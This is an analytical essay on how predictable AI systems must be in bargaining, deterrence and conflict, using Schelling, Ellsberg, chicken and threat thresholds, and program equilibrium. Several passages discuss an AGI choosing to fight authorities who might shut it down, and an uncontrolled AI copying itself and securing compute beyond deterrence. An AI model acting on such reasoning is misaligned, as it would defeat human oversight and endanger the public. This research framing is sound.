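# How Predictable an AI System Must Be to Other Parties in Bargaining, Deterrence and Conflict

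## Standoffs and the ideas used to analyse them

A standoff is a situation in which two sides can hurt each other, each wants a concession, and each has to guess what the other will do. The best-known case is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States wanted the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba and neither government knew how far the other would go. Strikes and price wars are smaller standoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a simple one in which two trucks carrying dynamite meet on a road wide enough for only one, and one of them has to back up.

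Each driver will back up if he expects the other to stay put, so each has to predict what the other will do while the other does the same. Schelling used "strategy" for this kind of problem, where the best course for each party depends on what the others do, as opposed to problems of skill or luck. He also stressed that the two sides share an interest. Both drivers want to avoid the explosion, just as strikers do not want to bankrupt the employer who pays them. Without that shared interest, the two sides would have nothing to bargain over and would simply fight.

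AI systems have started to take part in such contests, so far mostly by negotiating prices and payment terms. Defence writers are considering what happens when the stakes are higher. The tools for analysing these contests are older than AI systems and come mostly from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what several people choose.

### The game of chicken

Two drivers, A and B, speed towards each other down the middle of a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. If only one swerves, he loses a little face and the other gains a little. If neither swerves, they crash. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

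| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B going straight. If A swerves, he expects −1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is −*p*. If he goes straight, he expects −10 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), which is 1 − 11*p*. Swerving is better when −*p* is greater than 1 − 11*p*, which is when *p* is above 0.1. So A should swerve if he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that B will go straight. At *p* = 0.05, A expects 0.45 from going straight and −0.05 from swerving. At *p* = 0.2, he expects −1.2 from going straight and −0.2 from swerving.

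The cut-off falls as the crash gets worse. If the loss from a crash is 1,000 instead of 10, the same calculation gives a cut-off of 0.001, so going straight makes sense for A only if A is 99.9 per cent sure that B will swerve.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. "A swerves, B goes straight" is an equilibrium because A would fall from −1 to −10 by going straight, and B would fall from 1 to 0 by swerving. "A goes straight, B swerves" is another, for the same reasons. In a third, each driver goes straight at random one time in ten. The payoffs are the same for both drivers, so they don't determine which one will have to swerve. That depends on what each driver expects the other to do, so a driver who can change the other's forecast can win without changing anything else about the game.

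The classic way to do that is to throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. His *p* jumps to 1, and he swerves. The trick fails if he doesn't see the wheel thrown out, and it kills both drivers if he has just thrown out his own.

Kenneth Payne, in *AI Arms and Influence*, considers the opposite extreme, a driver certain to give way. A self-driving car built to stop for anyone in the road has a *p* close to zero, and pedestrians who know this can step out in front of it whenever they like. Jaguar Land Rover's concept car has large cartoon eyes on the front that turn towards a person waiting to cross, although it detects people with other sensors. Payne suggests that the eyes put some doubt back into the pedestrian's mind, but he offers no measurements to support this. The underlying point does follow from the table. If A is sure that B will swerve, A goes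 straight every time, so being easy to predict can put B at a disadvantage.

### Threats, promises and belief

Chicken leaves out nearly everything the two sides could say or do before they choose. Most of the vocabulary for these statements and actions comes from Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*.

*Deterrence* is the use of a threat to stop someone from acting, as in "one more step and I shoot". *Compellence*, a word Schelling coined, is the use of a threat to make someone act. When French troops occupied part of northern Italy in June 1945 and refused to leave, President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they withdrew, and they did. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling argued that compellence is usually harder. A side that wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely for the other side to move, but a side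 that wants to compel must act first and set a deadline. It must also explain how much compliance is enough, because "go back", unlike "stop where you are", doesn't specify how far.

*Credibility* is how strongly the other side believes that a threat or promise will be carried out. Schelling remarked that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. He also described a scene from the film *A High Wind in Jamaica* in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive keeps quiet because he knows that a dead man can't tell the captain anything, and that the captain knows this too.

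A threat also needs *assurance*, the threatened side's belief that it will be spared if it complies. The person making the threat must convey "and if you stop, I won't shoot", because someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the prospect of certain death may stun a man but gives him no choice. Blackmailers have trouble providing assurance because a victim who pays once has no guarantee against a second demand. An AI that demanded something and promised to ask for nothing further would face the same difficulty, unless the people on the other side had grounds for believing the promise.

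*Commitment* is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options, so that a threat or promise becomes believable. Throwing away the steering wheel is one such step. In another example, from Schelling, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, and he can prove this by showing the seller the contract. A commitment is only as strong as the obstacles to undoing it, and Schelling noted that the seller could offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet.

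A commitment changes an agent's *policy*, the full rule for what it does in each situation, as distinct from the single action it ends up taking. President Kennedy announced a policy on 22 October 1962 when he declared that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. No missile was launched, so nobody saw whether the United States would retaliate. Threats that work are normally not carried out, which means the other side has to judge a part of the policy that it hopes never to see in use. A long record of peaceful behaviour is rather weak evidence about that part.

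The last term is *type*, which means one of the sets of goals, costs or reasoning habits that an opponent might have. Suppose that one driver in twenty would rather crash than lose face and always goes straight, while the rest always swerve. A can't tell them apart, so his *p* is 0.05 and he goes straight. If one driver in five were the reckless type, his *p* would be 0.2 and he would swerve, even if the other driver was in fact going to swerve too. In both cases, A uses the share of reckless drivers to estimate how likely the other driver is to go straight, then compares that estimate with the same cut-off as before.

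### Adviser, delegate, independent party

An AI can enter a standoff in three quite different positions, and the position settles who has to forecast what.

An AI system acting as an *adviser* recommends moves to a human, who decides. A rival state facing a president with an AI adviser still has to forecast the president, but it must also guess what the system recommends and how often the president follows it, both of which are hard to see from outside. If leaders mostly follow the advice, forecasting the leader largely means forecasting the model, which is one reason researchers have been running language models through simulated crises. In *AI as Strategist*, Michael Mazarr (2026) doubts that leaders will ever hand over strategic decisions completely. But he points to evidence that people tend to surrender their judgement to an AI that can do tiring and uncertain thinking for them. He also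 imagines leaders who are afraid to take back control because the exchange of moves has become too fast for them, which would leave the system effectively making the decisions.

A *delegate* acts on someone's behalf, by negotiating or by executing a threat. AI delegates already negotiate in ordinary commerce. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) relays a claim by Pactum, which sells negotiation bots, that Walmart has used them to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. A supplier facing such a bot has to predict whether it will accept thirty-day terms and whether it has the authority to walk away.

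Schelling, writing about human agents in 1960, explained why using an agent changes the bargaining. The agent may have instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side, so pressing it is useless. Or it may have its own incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court over a car accident more convincingly than the motorist it represents, because the company has a reputation to protect for future cases.

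Recent experiments give the first of these ideas some support. The survey *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes behavioural studies in which delegating decisions to an autonomous agent seems to work as a commitment, because once the game is under way the person can no longer change course in anger at what the others have done. The results were promising in games where a group tries to avert a shared loss. They may not carry over to a contest between enemies, which delegation could either calm or inflame. This uncertainty becomes urgent when the agent's job is to retaliate automatically.

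Instructions commit a delegate only if the other side can read them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has been considering whether to give AI agents user-signed documents setting out what the agent may and may not do, according to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, a Russian-language article relaying the Financial Times. The company declined to comment. Such a document could help or hurt the user, depending on the limit it states. Schelling's house buyer would gain by sending an agent whose document showed a limit of $16,000. If it showed $20,000, the most he would really pay, the seller could hold out for that amount.

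Often the other party also delegates to an AI, so one AI has to predict another. In an Anthropic trial called Project Deal, 69 agents based on Claude bought and sold employees' belongings, with no human intervening during the bargaining. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reported that they closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. Agents using the stronger model, Claude Opus, averaged about two more deals each than those using the weaker Claude Haiku, and the people they represented didn't always notice the difference.

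The other side may not even know whether an AI is involved. In the negotiation experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players could use an AI that advised them, one that coached them, or a delegate that made and carried out the move for them. Everyone in a given game had the same type of AI available and could use it or act alone. To keep prejudice against machines out of the results, the experimenters hid whether a player had used the AI, so opponents saw only the offers and the reasons given for them. Much real bargaining by text message is similar, because someone trying to predict what a buyer will do may not know whether the buyer or an AI is choosing the offers.

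An *independent party* is an AI that pursues its own goals and acts for nobody else. Here the forecasters are governments and the public, who must decide whether to leave the system running. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this decision as a two-player game between human authorities and an AGI, meaning an AI with general abilities at least comparable to a person's. The authorities can trust the AGI or try to shut it down first, and the AGI can cooperate or fight. The outcome depends on Δ, the AGI's net incentive to fight. Trust and cooperation can be an equilibrium if Δ is below zero, but conflict is the only equilibrium if Δ is zero or more.

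In chicken, a driver who expects aggression gives way, but in this game a government that expects aggression from an AGI strikes first. Schelling made the same observation about surprise attack, where an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. So an AI that looked dangerous might win concessions in a standoff like chicken but provoke its own shutdown in this one.

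Whether anyone could deter such a system is disputed. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that a highly capable AI outside human control is unlikely to share the incentives on which deterrence relies, and that once it can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, sanctions and perhaps even force may lose their effect. The second claim seems stronger than the first. Coercion requires an opponent that can understand the threat, can control its own actions and has something to lose, but the opponent doesn't have to feel fear. An AI with goals has something to lose as long as others can interfere with those goals. Like an unbeatable army, an AI that nobody can interfere with can't be deterred, because it loses nothing by ignoring threats.

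In all three roles, the other side has to ask how much of the AI's behaviour it needs to predict, and how accurately. The AI's *forecastability* is how accurately the other side can predict its behaviour from what it can observe. In chicken, a rough forecast is enough if it falls on the correct side of the 0.1 threshold.

It also matters whether an AI, or its owner, can benefit from being hard to predict. Schelling thought people sometimes could. He wrote that a man who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

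Doubt about the AI's goals and doubt about its rationality are separate problems. The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game can be treated as uncertainty about payoffs, or what the players want. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) notes that models built on his work assume by convention that every player makes the best choice given his beliefs. A driver in such a model may be unsure whether the other driver prefers a crash to losing face, but the model excludes any doubt about whether the other has misjudged the distance.

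## What must be predictable, and how accurately

Suppose an AI system controls the missiles that guard a disputed strait, and its owner has announced that it will fire on any foreign warship that enters. A captain waiting outside could try to forecast several things. One is the system's next action, such as whether it will switch on its radar in the next ten minutes. Another is its policy, including what it would do about a ship that strayed in by mistake. If the policy involves chance, he could try to learn the probabilities. He might find out that it fires on six intruders in ten, for instance, without knowing whether it would fire on his ship. Or he could forecast only the outcome, which is whether his ship gets through.

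### Moves and outcomes

Outcomes are sometimes much easier to forecast than the actions that lead to them. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. His best guess at the next move is whatever looks good to him, and he would make the same guess for either player. But he can predict that Kasparov will win.

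His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and he would be just as confident if the friend's house were on the other side of town. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

Good probabilities for every move do not guarantee a good forecast of the result. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on predicting agents smarter than oneself, gives a counterexample. An observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, might make in any position. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same forecast for both machines on every turn, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. An odd move by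 Deep Blue probably means that it found something better than he did, while an odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. He can expect different results from the same move probabilities only because he lacks the computing power to follow every line of play to its end.

A weaker player can't predict every move a stronger one will make. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. As Deep Blue's programmers made it better at chess than they were, they lost the ability to predict its moves unaided but grew more confident of the result. The principle doesn't apply to games as simple as noughts and crosses, where everyone can work out the best play.

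Surprises are harder to interpret when the observer is unsure what kind of opponent he faces. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, a companion essay, Yudkowsky wrote that the more a stronger player's move surprised him, the more confident he became of losing. A reader replied that an opponent moving at random would surprise him just as much, and that he should then expect to win. In 1997, Kasparov took a strange move by Deep Blue for a sign of superior intelligence when a software bug had caused it, according to *The least expected* (2012), a post on the blog Slightly East of New that draws on Wired and the forecaster Nate Silver. A captain who sees the missile system swing its launchers away from the strait has the same problem, because the movement could be a trap or a fault.

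The chess example applies only partly to a standoff. The rules of chess fix what both players want, whereas an AI's goals may be in doubt. The captain also needs two forecasts, one for entering the strait and one for staying out. Mr. G has only one, "Kasparov wins," which holds whatever he does, so it gives him a reason to resign but no reason to prefer one move to another. The captain's forecasts can be limited to outcomes, but those outcomes must differ.

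### Transparency, consistency, control and credibility

People who call for predictable AI often mean a system that outsiders can inspect or its owner can stop. These properties can help others forecast what the system will do, but a system can have either one and still be unpredictable.

*Transparency* means that others can see how a system works, but they may still be unable to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers had all of its code but couldn't predict its next move. An opaque system can also be predictable. One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that we know almost nothing about how Kasparov wins, but we can predict from his record that he will. The same reader noted that someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the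 room.

*Consistency* means doing the same thing whenever the situation is the same. A missile system that fires on six in ten intruding ships, chosen at random, isn't consistent, but a captain who knows the figure can accurately forecast his risk. A system that decided whether to fire by applying a secret formula to the date and the ship's registration number would be consistent, but its behaviour would look random to anyone who didn't know the formula.

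*Controllability* is the degree to which someone can change what a system does. The owner of a minefield can't make a mine spare a particular ship, though everyone knows what the mine will do. An owner who can override the missile system at any moment has much more control, which may well be a good thing, but the captain then has to predict what the owner will do as well as what the machine will do.

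A threat or assurance is credible if the other party believes it, but that belief can be wrong. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, describe how Muammar al-Qaddafi repeatedly sought and received American assurances in 2003 that the United States would not press for regime change, and then dismantled his nuclear programme. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, arguably breaking its word. Qaddafi had found the assurance credible enough to act on, but it did not reliably predict what the United States would do eight years later. A party can also disbelieve a threat that is real. For example, a captain may dismiss a system's threat to fire as a bluff, even though test records he could have read show that it fires every time.

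### The threshold for deterrence

To work out how much the captain must know before staying out is the better choice, let *G* be what his side gains if he enters the strait and gets away with it, and *L* what it loses if the system fires on him. Staying out and coming to no harm counts as 0. Let *p* be the chance that the system punishes him if he enters, and *q* the chance that it punishes him even if he stays out. The chance *q* covers every way compliance can fail to protect him, including a sensor error, bad faith or a new demand backed by the same missiles.

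If he enters, he expects (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. If he stays out, he expects −*qL*. Staying out is better when

*p*(*G* + *L*) − *qL* > *G*.

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, this means that *p* has to be greater than 0.10 + 0.90*q*.

| Chance of punishment after compliance (*q*) | Chance needed after defiance (*p* must exceed) | Smallest gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.095 |
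| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The first row has the same cut-off as the game of chicken, where the ratio of possible gain to possible loss from going straight was also 1 to 9.

If *p* and *q* are equal, no level of danger deters the captain. If both are 0.9, for example, entering has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 90 = −80, and staying out has an expected value of −81. The danger is the same either way, so the captain does better to enter for the small chance of a gain.

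More destructive missiles don't solve this. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an analysis of threats, lists a target with a great deal to lose among the conditions that favour an extortionist. The formula gives the same result when *q* is zero, since raising *L* from 90 to 990 then cuts the required *p* from 0.10 to 0.01. But at *q* = 0.20 the same increase only cuts it from 0.28 to 0.208, and no increase can bring it below 0.20, so a system that attacks one compliant ship in five has to attack more than one defiant ship in five.

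The accuracy the captain needs depends on how far the true figures are from the threshold. Suppose the system really punishes 90 per cent of intruders and 1 per cent of ships that stay out. The threshold is then 0.109, so he could estimate *p* as low as 0.11 and still make the right choice. If the true figures are 0.15 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.145, and an error of one percentage point in *p* could lead him to enter the strait. A single standard of accuracy for every AI system therefore makes little sense. If a designer widens the gap between the rates at which the system punishes intruders and other ships, the captain's forecasts can be less accurate. At these payoffs, cutting the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points helps as much as raising *p* by nine.

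The captain chooses whichever option he expects to turn out better. The system's behaviour affects that comparison only through *p*, *q* and the size of *L*. When *p* equals *q*, entering is never worse than staying out, so a threat can work only if he expects the system to treat defiance and compliance differently. Once he is confident that the difference is large enough, his choice won't change if he learns more about the system, such as how it picks its targets, which missile it would use or how it would respond to a fishing boat.

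This reasoning assumes that he has only two options and that he weighs them by their expected value. Both assumptions can be wrong, and if he has more than two options, false alarms can be much more dangerous than the table implies.

### Critical risk and assurance

When *q* is zero, the threshold is *G* divided by *G* + *L*. Writers on international crises call this the target's *critical risk*, the highest chance of punishment at which it would still defy. The idea is associated with Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a March 1959 lecture, describes a game in which a victim can resist or comply and a threatener can accept or punish. Punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off too, so the victim has reason to doubt that he would do it.

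Critical risk makes that difficulty look smaller. The threatener only has to convince the victim that the probability of punishment is higher than the victim's critical risk, even if punishment remains unlikely. If the victim stands to gain 10 by resisting and to lose 9,990 if punished, a probability just over one in a thousand is enough. Ellsberg listed four ways to make a threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or being irrational.

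All four raise *p*, but none lowers *q* unless the threatener makes sure it does, and appearing irrational may raise *q*. McManus, in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, quotes Ellsberg on a blackmailer who seems "at least 1% likely to do anything". If "anything" includes attacking a victim who has complied, then *p* and *q* are both 0.01, and the victim has no reason to give in, even though 0.01 is ten times his critical risk. With *q* at 0.01, *p* would have to be about 0.011 to give him a reason. Ellsberg also described a blackmailer who is perfectly predictable but has unusual payoffs, such as complete indifference to the cost of war. That blackmailer could combine a high *p* with a low *q*.

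Critical risk also takes the victim's estimate of *p* as given. Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, tried to give the idea a sounder basis by modelling a nuclear crisis as a series of moves between two sides with incomplete information. In such a model, each move can change what the other side believes, so the model must also explain the estimate.

The *q* in the formula accounts for assurance. Schelling wrote that coercive violence has to be anticipated and "avoidable by accommodation", and the captain's two probabilities correspond to those conditions. Schelling also gave an example from home, where he sometimes relied on the vague threat that his children would make him angry if they misbehaved. He found that the threat became worthless as soon as one child pointed out to another that "Daddy's mad already." It failed because his anger, though no less likely, no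 longer depended on what the child did.

Assurance is easier to give in deterrence than in compellence. Schelling observed that a promise not to shoot if the other side stays back is confirmed every day that both sides hold to it. But a blackmailer's promise not to come back for more can't be tested until the victim has paid, so it has to rest on a long record of kept promises. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* add that someone who makes a threat loses something if it fails, whereas someone who makes a promise loses something if it succeeds. To keep its promise, an AI system that has just won a concession has to give up the chance of winning another, just when it has learned that its threats work.

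Cebul and colleagues argue that this problem explains a good deal of history. They cite a review of fifteen prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete success. If credible threats were all that mattered, the most powerful country in the world should have done better. They propose that power makes threats more believable and assurances less so. Suppose a target has a lot at stake, so that *G* is 60, *L* is 40 and the required *p* is 0.60 + 0.40*q*. A weak challenger with a *p* of 0.70 and a *q* of 0.10 succeeds, because its *p* exceeds the threshold of 0.64. A strong challenger with a *p* of 0.90 fails if its *q* is 0.80, because the threshold is then 0.92.

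They tested the idea by asking a nationally representative sample of Americans to respond to imagined confrontations with China, varying how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances less so, while a reputation for restraint made the assurances more credible. The experiment can't show how large these effects would be in a real crisis, because the respondents weren't leaders facing a war. But it measured belief in the threats and the assurances separately, which is very hard to do with historical records.

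Iraq shows why the distinction matters. After the first Gulf War, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained that UN weapons inspectors responded the same way whether Iraq met 20 per cent of their demands or 70 per cent, and that it had no guarantee against another attack in either case. That is close to saying that *p* equals *q*. Cebul and colleagues also mention evidence that Saddam Hussein expected other powers to hold the United States back, which would mean that *p* was too low. Both explanations predict defiance, but they call for opposite remedies. More troops on the border might raise a *p* that was too low, but they could also convince a government that it would be attacked whatever it did.

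*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on coercion, calls this conflict the assurance dilemma, because the steps that make a threat more believable and more severe undermine the promise not to carry it out if the target complies. The dilemma could be acute for an AI system. Removing the off switch from the missile system makes its threat harder to dismiss, but it also means that nobody can stop the system from firing on the wrong ship.

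### Misread compliance, exploited restraint and hidden deadlines

Suppose the system fires on every ship that enters the strait, so *p* is 1, but sometimes also fires by mistake on ships that stay out. By the formula, staying out is still better at any error rate below 100 per cent. If the system fires on half of the ships that stay out, for example, a captain who stays out expects to lose 45, while one who enters is certain to lose 90.

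The answer changes if his government has another option, such as destroying the launchers at a loss of 30. It will prefer that to complying when *q* is above one-third, because the expected loss from complying, 90*q*, is then more than 30. False alarms can therefore make attacking first more attractive than complying, much as Schelling warned when he wrote about surprise attack, though entering the strait remains unattractive.

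The risk of error also accumulates, because deterrence has no end date. If the chance of a wrongful attack is 5 per cent a month, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46 per cent, and the expected loss from the first one is about 41. A government that would tolerate the system for a month might destroy it rather than tolerate it for a year.

If the system misses intruders and wrongly accuses innocent ships at the same rate, it deters as long as that rate is below 47 per cent. For the target with *G* = 60 and *L* = 40, the limit falls to about 29 per cent. So a fairly poor sensor can support a threat against a target with little to gain, but not against one with a lot to gain.

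The target itself causes some apparent misreadings. Schelling noted that a country is unlikely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the border, and that an official on the other side may really not have received his orders. A government that wants to comply can't control every boat. If the system fires at any crossing, complying still leaves the risk that a stray boat will draw fire, so *q* should include that risk. Ignoring small incursions is an easy way to reduce it.

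But the other side can exploit this tolerance once it learns where the limit is. Schelling described a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Governments do the same when they send a ship slightly over a line, ready to call it an accident if anyone objects. If entering the strait is worth 10 and the system ignores any step worth 2 or less, five steps worth 2 each gain the full 10 without fighting. Opponents similarly exploited the restraint of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in Kenneth Payne's simulated crises.

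Schelling suggested a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, like a booby trap placed at random where reliable tripwires are too expensive. For a step worth 2 and a punishment of 90, the critical risk is 2 divided by 92, or about 0.022. A 3 per cent chance of firing on each small intrusion would therefore be enough to deter it, provided that ships which stay out are safe. But the system would occasionally kill people over a trivial trespass, and its owner would bear the consequences.

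Other parties therefore need to know how restrained an AI system is towards those who comply and, separately, towards those who defy it. The target of a threat has a reason to comply because it expects to be spared if it does, and that reason weakens if it expects to be spared anyway. Training that made a system gentler in every situation would lower both *p* and *q*, and its threats could stop working even though it had become safer to live beside.

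A hidden deadline causes a different kind of failure. A system might follow a fixed policy of ignoring every ship for 200 days and firing on intruders from day 201. Laplace's rule of succession, a common way to estimate risk from an unbroken record, would put the chance of an attack on day 201 at 1 in 202. A captain who predicted "no attack" every morning would have been right on 200 of the 201 days, an accuracy of 99.5 per cent, but would have failed to predict the attack.

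An announced deadline avoids this problem because the captain knows when *p* will jump and can leave before it does. Schelling noted that a deadline can be too short to meet, or so long that compliance is unnecessary. A secret deadline gives the captain no reason to comply because he doesn't know it exists. He needs a good forecast for the situation in which he has to choose, and a high average score over quiet days doesn't guarantee one.

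### Targets who do not calculate

Real captains don't calculate 0.10 + 0.90*q*. Ellsberg conceded in 1959 that estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and concluded that successful blackmail is an art beyond the scope of logic. If people weigh losses and dangers differently from how they are weighted in the formula, the numbers in the table will be wrong.

*Loss aversion*, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, changes these numbers considerably. Suppose the captain feels losses twice as strongly as gains. He is then easier to deter, because his *L* is effectively 180 instead of 90. His critical risk falls from 0.10 to about 0.05, and at *q* = 0.20 the required *p* falls from 0.28 to about 0.24.

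But this depends on what he counts as a loss. Suppose his ship is already in the strait and the system demands that he leave. Leaving now feels like losing 10, and staying and taking fire feels like losing 100. Doubling both losses leaves their ratio unchanged, so his critical risk goes back to 0.10. People also tend to feel each additional unit of loss less than the one before. If losing 100 feels only five times as bad as losing 10, his critical risk is 0.20, four times what it was when he was outside the strait hoping for a gain. This is another reason to expect compellence to be harder than deterrence.

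Fear mainly distorts people's estimates of how likely the system is to fire. A frightened captain may overestimate the chance that it will fire if he enters, which makes the threat more effective. He may also believe that it will fire on anything, in which case he no longer trusts the assurance that he is safe if he stays out, and attacking the launchers looks sensible. The side making the threat can't easily choose which of these fears to create.

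The requirement that *p* be greater than *q* is much more robust than any number in the table. When the two are equal, disaster is equally likely whether the captain enters or stays out, and entering gains him *G* if there is no disaster. He therefore does better to enter, however much he dreads the disaster. The exceptions are people who don't connect their choice with its results at all. Someone in a panic may obey a threat even when obeying does nothing to avert the disaster, or may rush into the strait, and we can't predict which from any threshold.

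The survey by Cebul and colleagues fits this view, because respondents reacted to assurances as well as to threats without being given a formula. The survey doesn't show whether a particular government's critical risk is 0.05 or 0.20, so a system that only just exceeds the calculated threshold may fail to deter that government.

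## AI systems that opponents can inspect, copy or simulate

A captain who faces a human commander can study what the commander has said and done, but can't test beforehand how the commander will respond to a ship. If software controls the missiles, the captain may be able to test its response, provided the owner has published the code to make its threat believable or a spy has stolen it. He can run a copy of the system, show it a simulated ship entering the strait and see whether it fires. After a thousand such runs, and a thousand more with a ship that stays out, he can estimate *p* and *q* separately without anyone getting hurt.

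*Simulation of an opponent* means running a copy or model of an agent to see what it would do before choosing one's own move. It can reveal parts of a policy that don't show while the agent behaves peacefully. For example, a captain could discover the secret day-201 deadline by setting the copy's clock forward, and could learn which ships the secret formula exempts by trying enough dates and registration numbers.

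An opponent could also read the system's code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) compares this to one company reading another's bylaws. Reading the code works best for short programs. A large language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read this way, so running a copy usually reveals more. But the copy needs the same inputs as the original to behave the same way. A rival who pays for access to the commercial model that a foreign ministry uses doesn't get the ministry's private instructions or the messages the ministry's system has received since.

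### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who can't bind themselves to cooperate end up with 1 each.

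*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) modifies the game so that each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before it moves. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1. Neither player can gain by replacing their own program, so the pair is called a *program equilibrium*.

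The programs succeed because their promise to cooperate is conditional. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment can overcome the prisoner's dilemma, but an unconditional one can't. A player bound to cooperate whatever the other player does gets 0 against a defector.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to, which is 1 in this game. Some of these outcomes favor one player. For example, the programs could use a shared coin toss, with both players cooperating on heads and only the second cooperating on tails. The first player would average 4 and the second 1.5, but the second would have no reason to withdraw because they would then get only 1. The players therefore still have to agree on an outcome, even though reading each other's code lets them enforce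 it.

The exact-match rule is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python, the two programs defect against each other. Two governments that both wanted to cooperate could therefore fail to do so because their engineers used different programming languages.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaced code comparison with simulation. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the resulting move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates outright. If ε is 0.05, this takes about 20 runs on average. Every program further up the chain copies that cooperation, so both players get 3. A program that always defects would get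 an expected payoff of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 against Oesterheld's program.

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, showed that his simulating program also cooperates with a different kind of program, one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a large gap between the outcomes that simulating programs of this kind were known to achieve and the full range in Tennenholtz's theorem.

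### Paying to simulate

Often only one side can inspect the other, and doing so takes resources. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study this case in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, using the example of a client deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings. The company chooses whether the AI will manage them faithfully or steal them. In the simplified version below, the client's payoff comes first and the company's second.

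| | AI keeps faith | AI betrays |
|---|---|---|
| **Client trusts** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Client refuses** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the client trusts the company, it gets 2 by betraying her and 1 by honoring her trust. She knows this and refuses to trust it, so both get 0. This is a model of assurance, because a government asked to disarm in return for a promise of safety is in the client's position.

Now suppose the client can pay 0.1 to run a copy that shows exactly what the AI will do. If she runs it, she trusts the AI only if the copy cooperates. Cooperation still isn't certain, because if the AI always cooperated, she would save the 0.1 by trusting it without running the copy, and the company would then gain by making the AI betray her.

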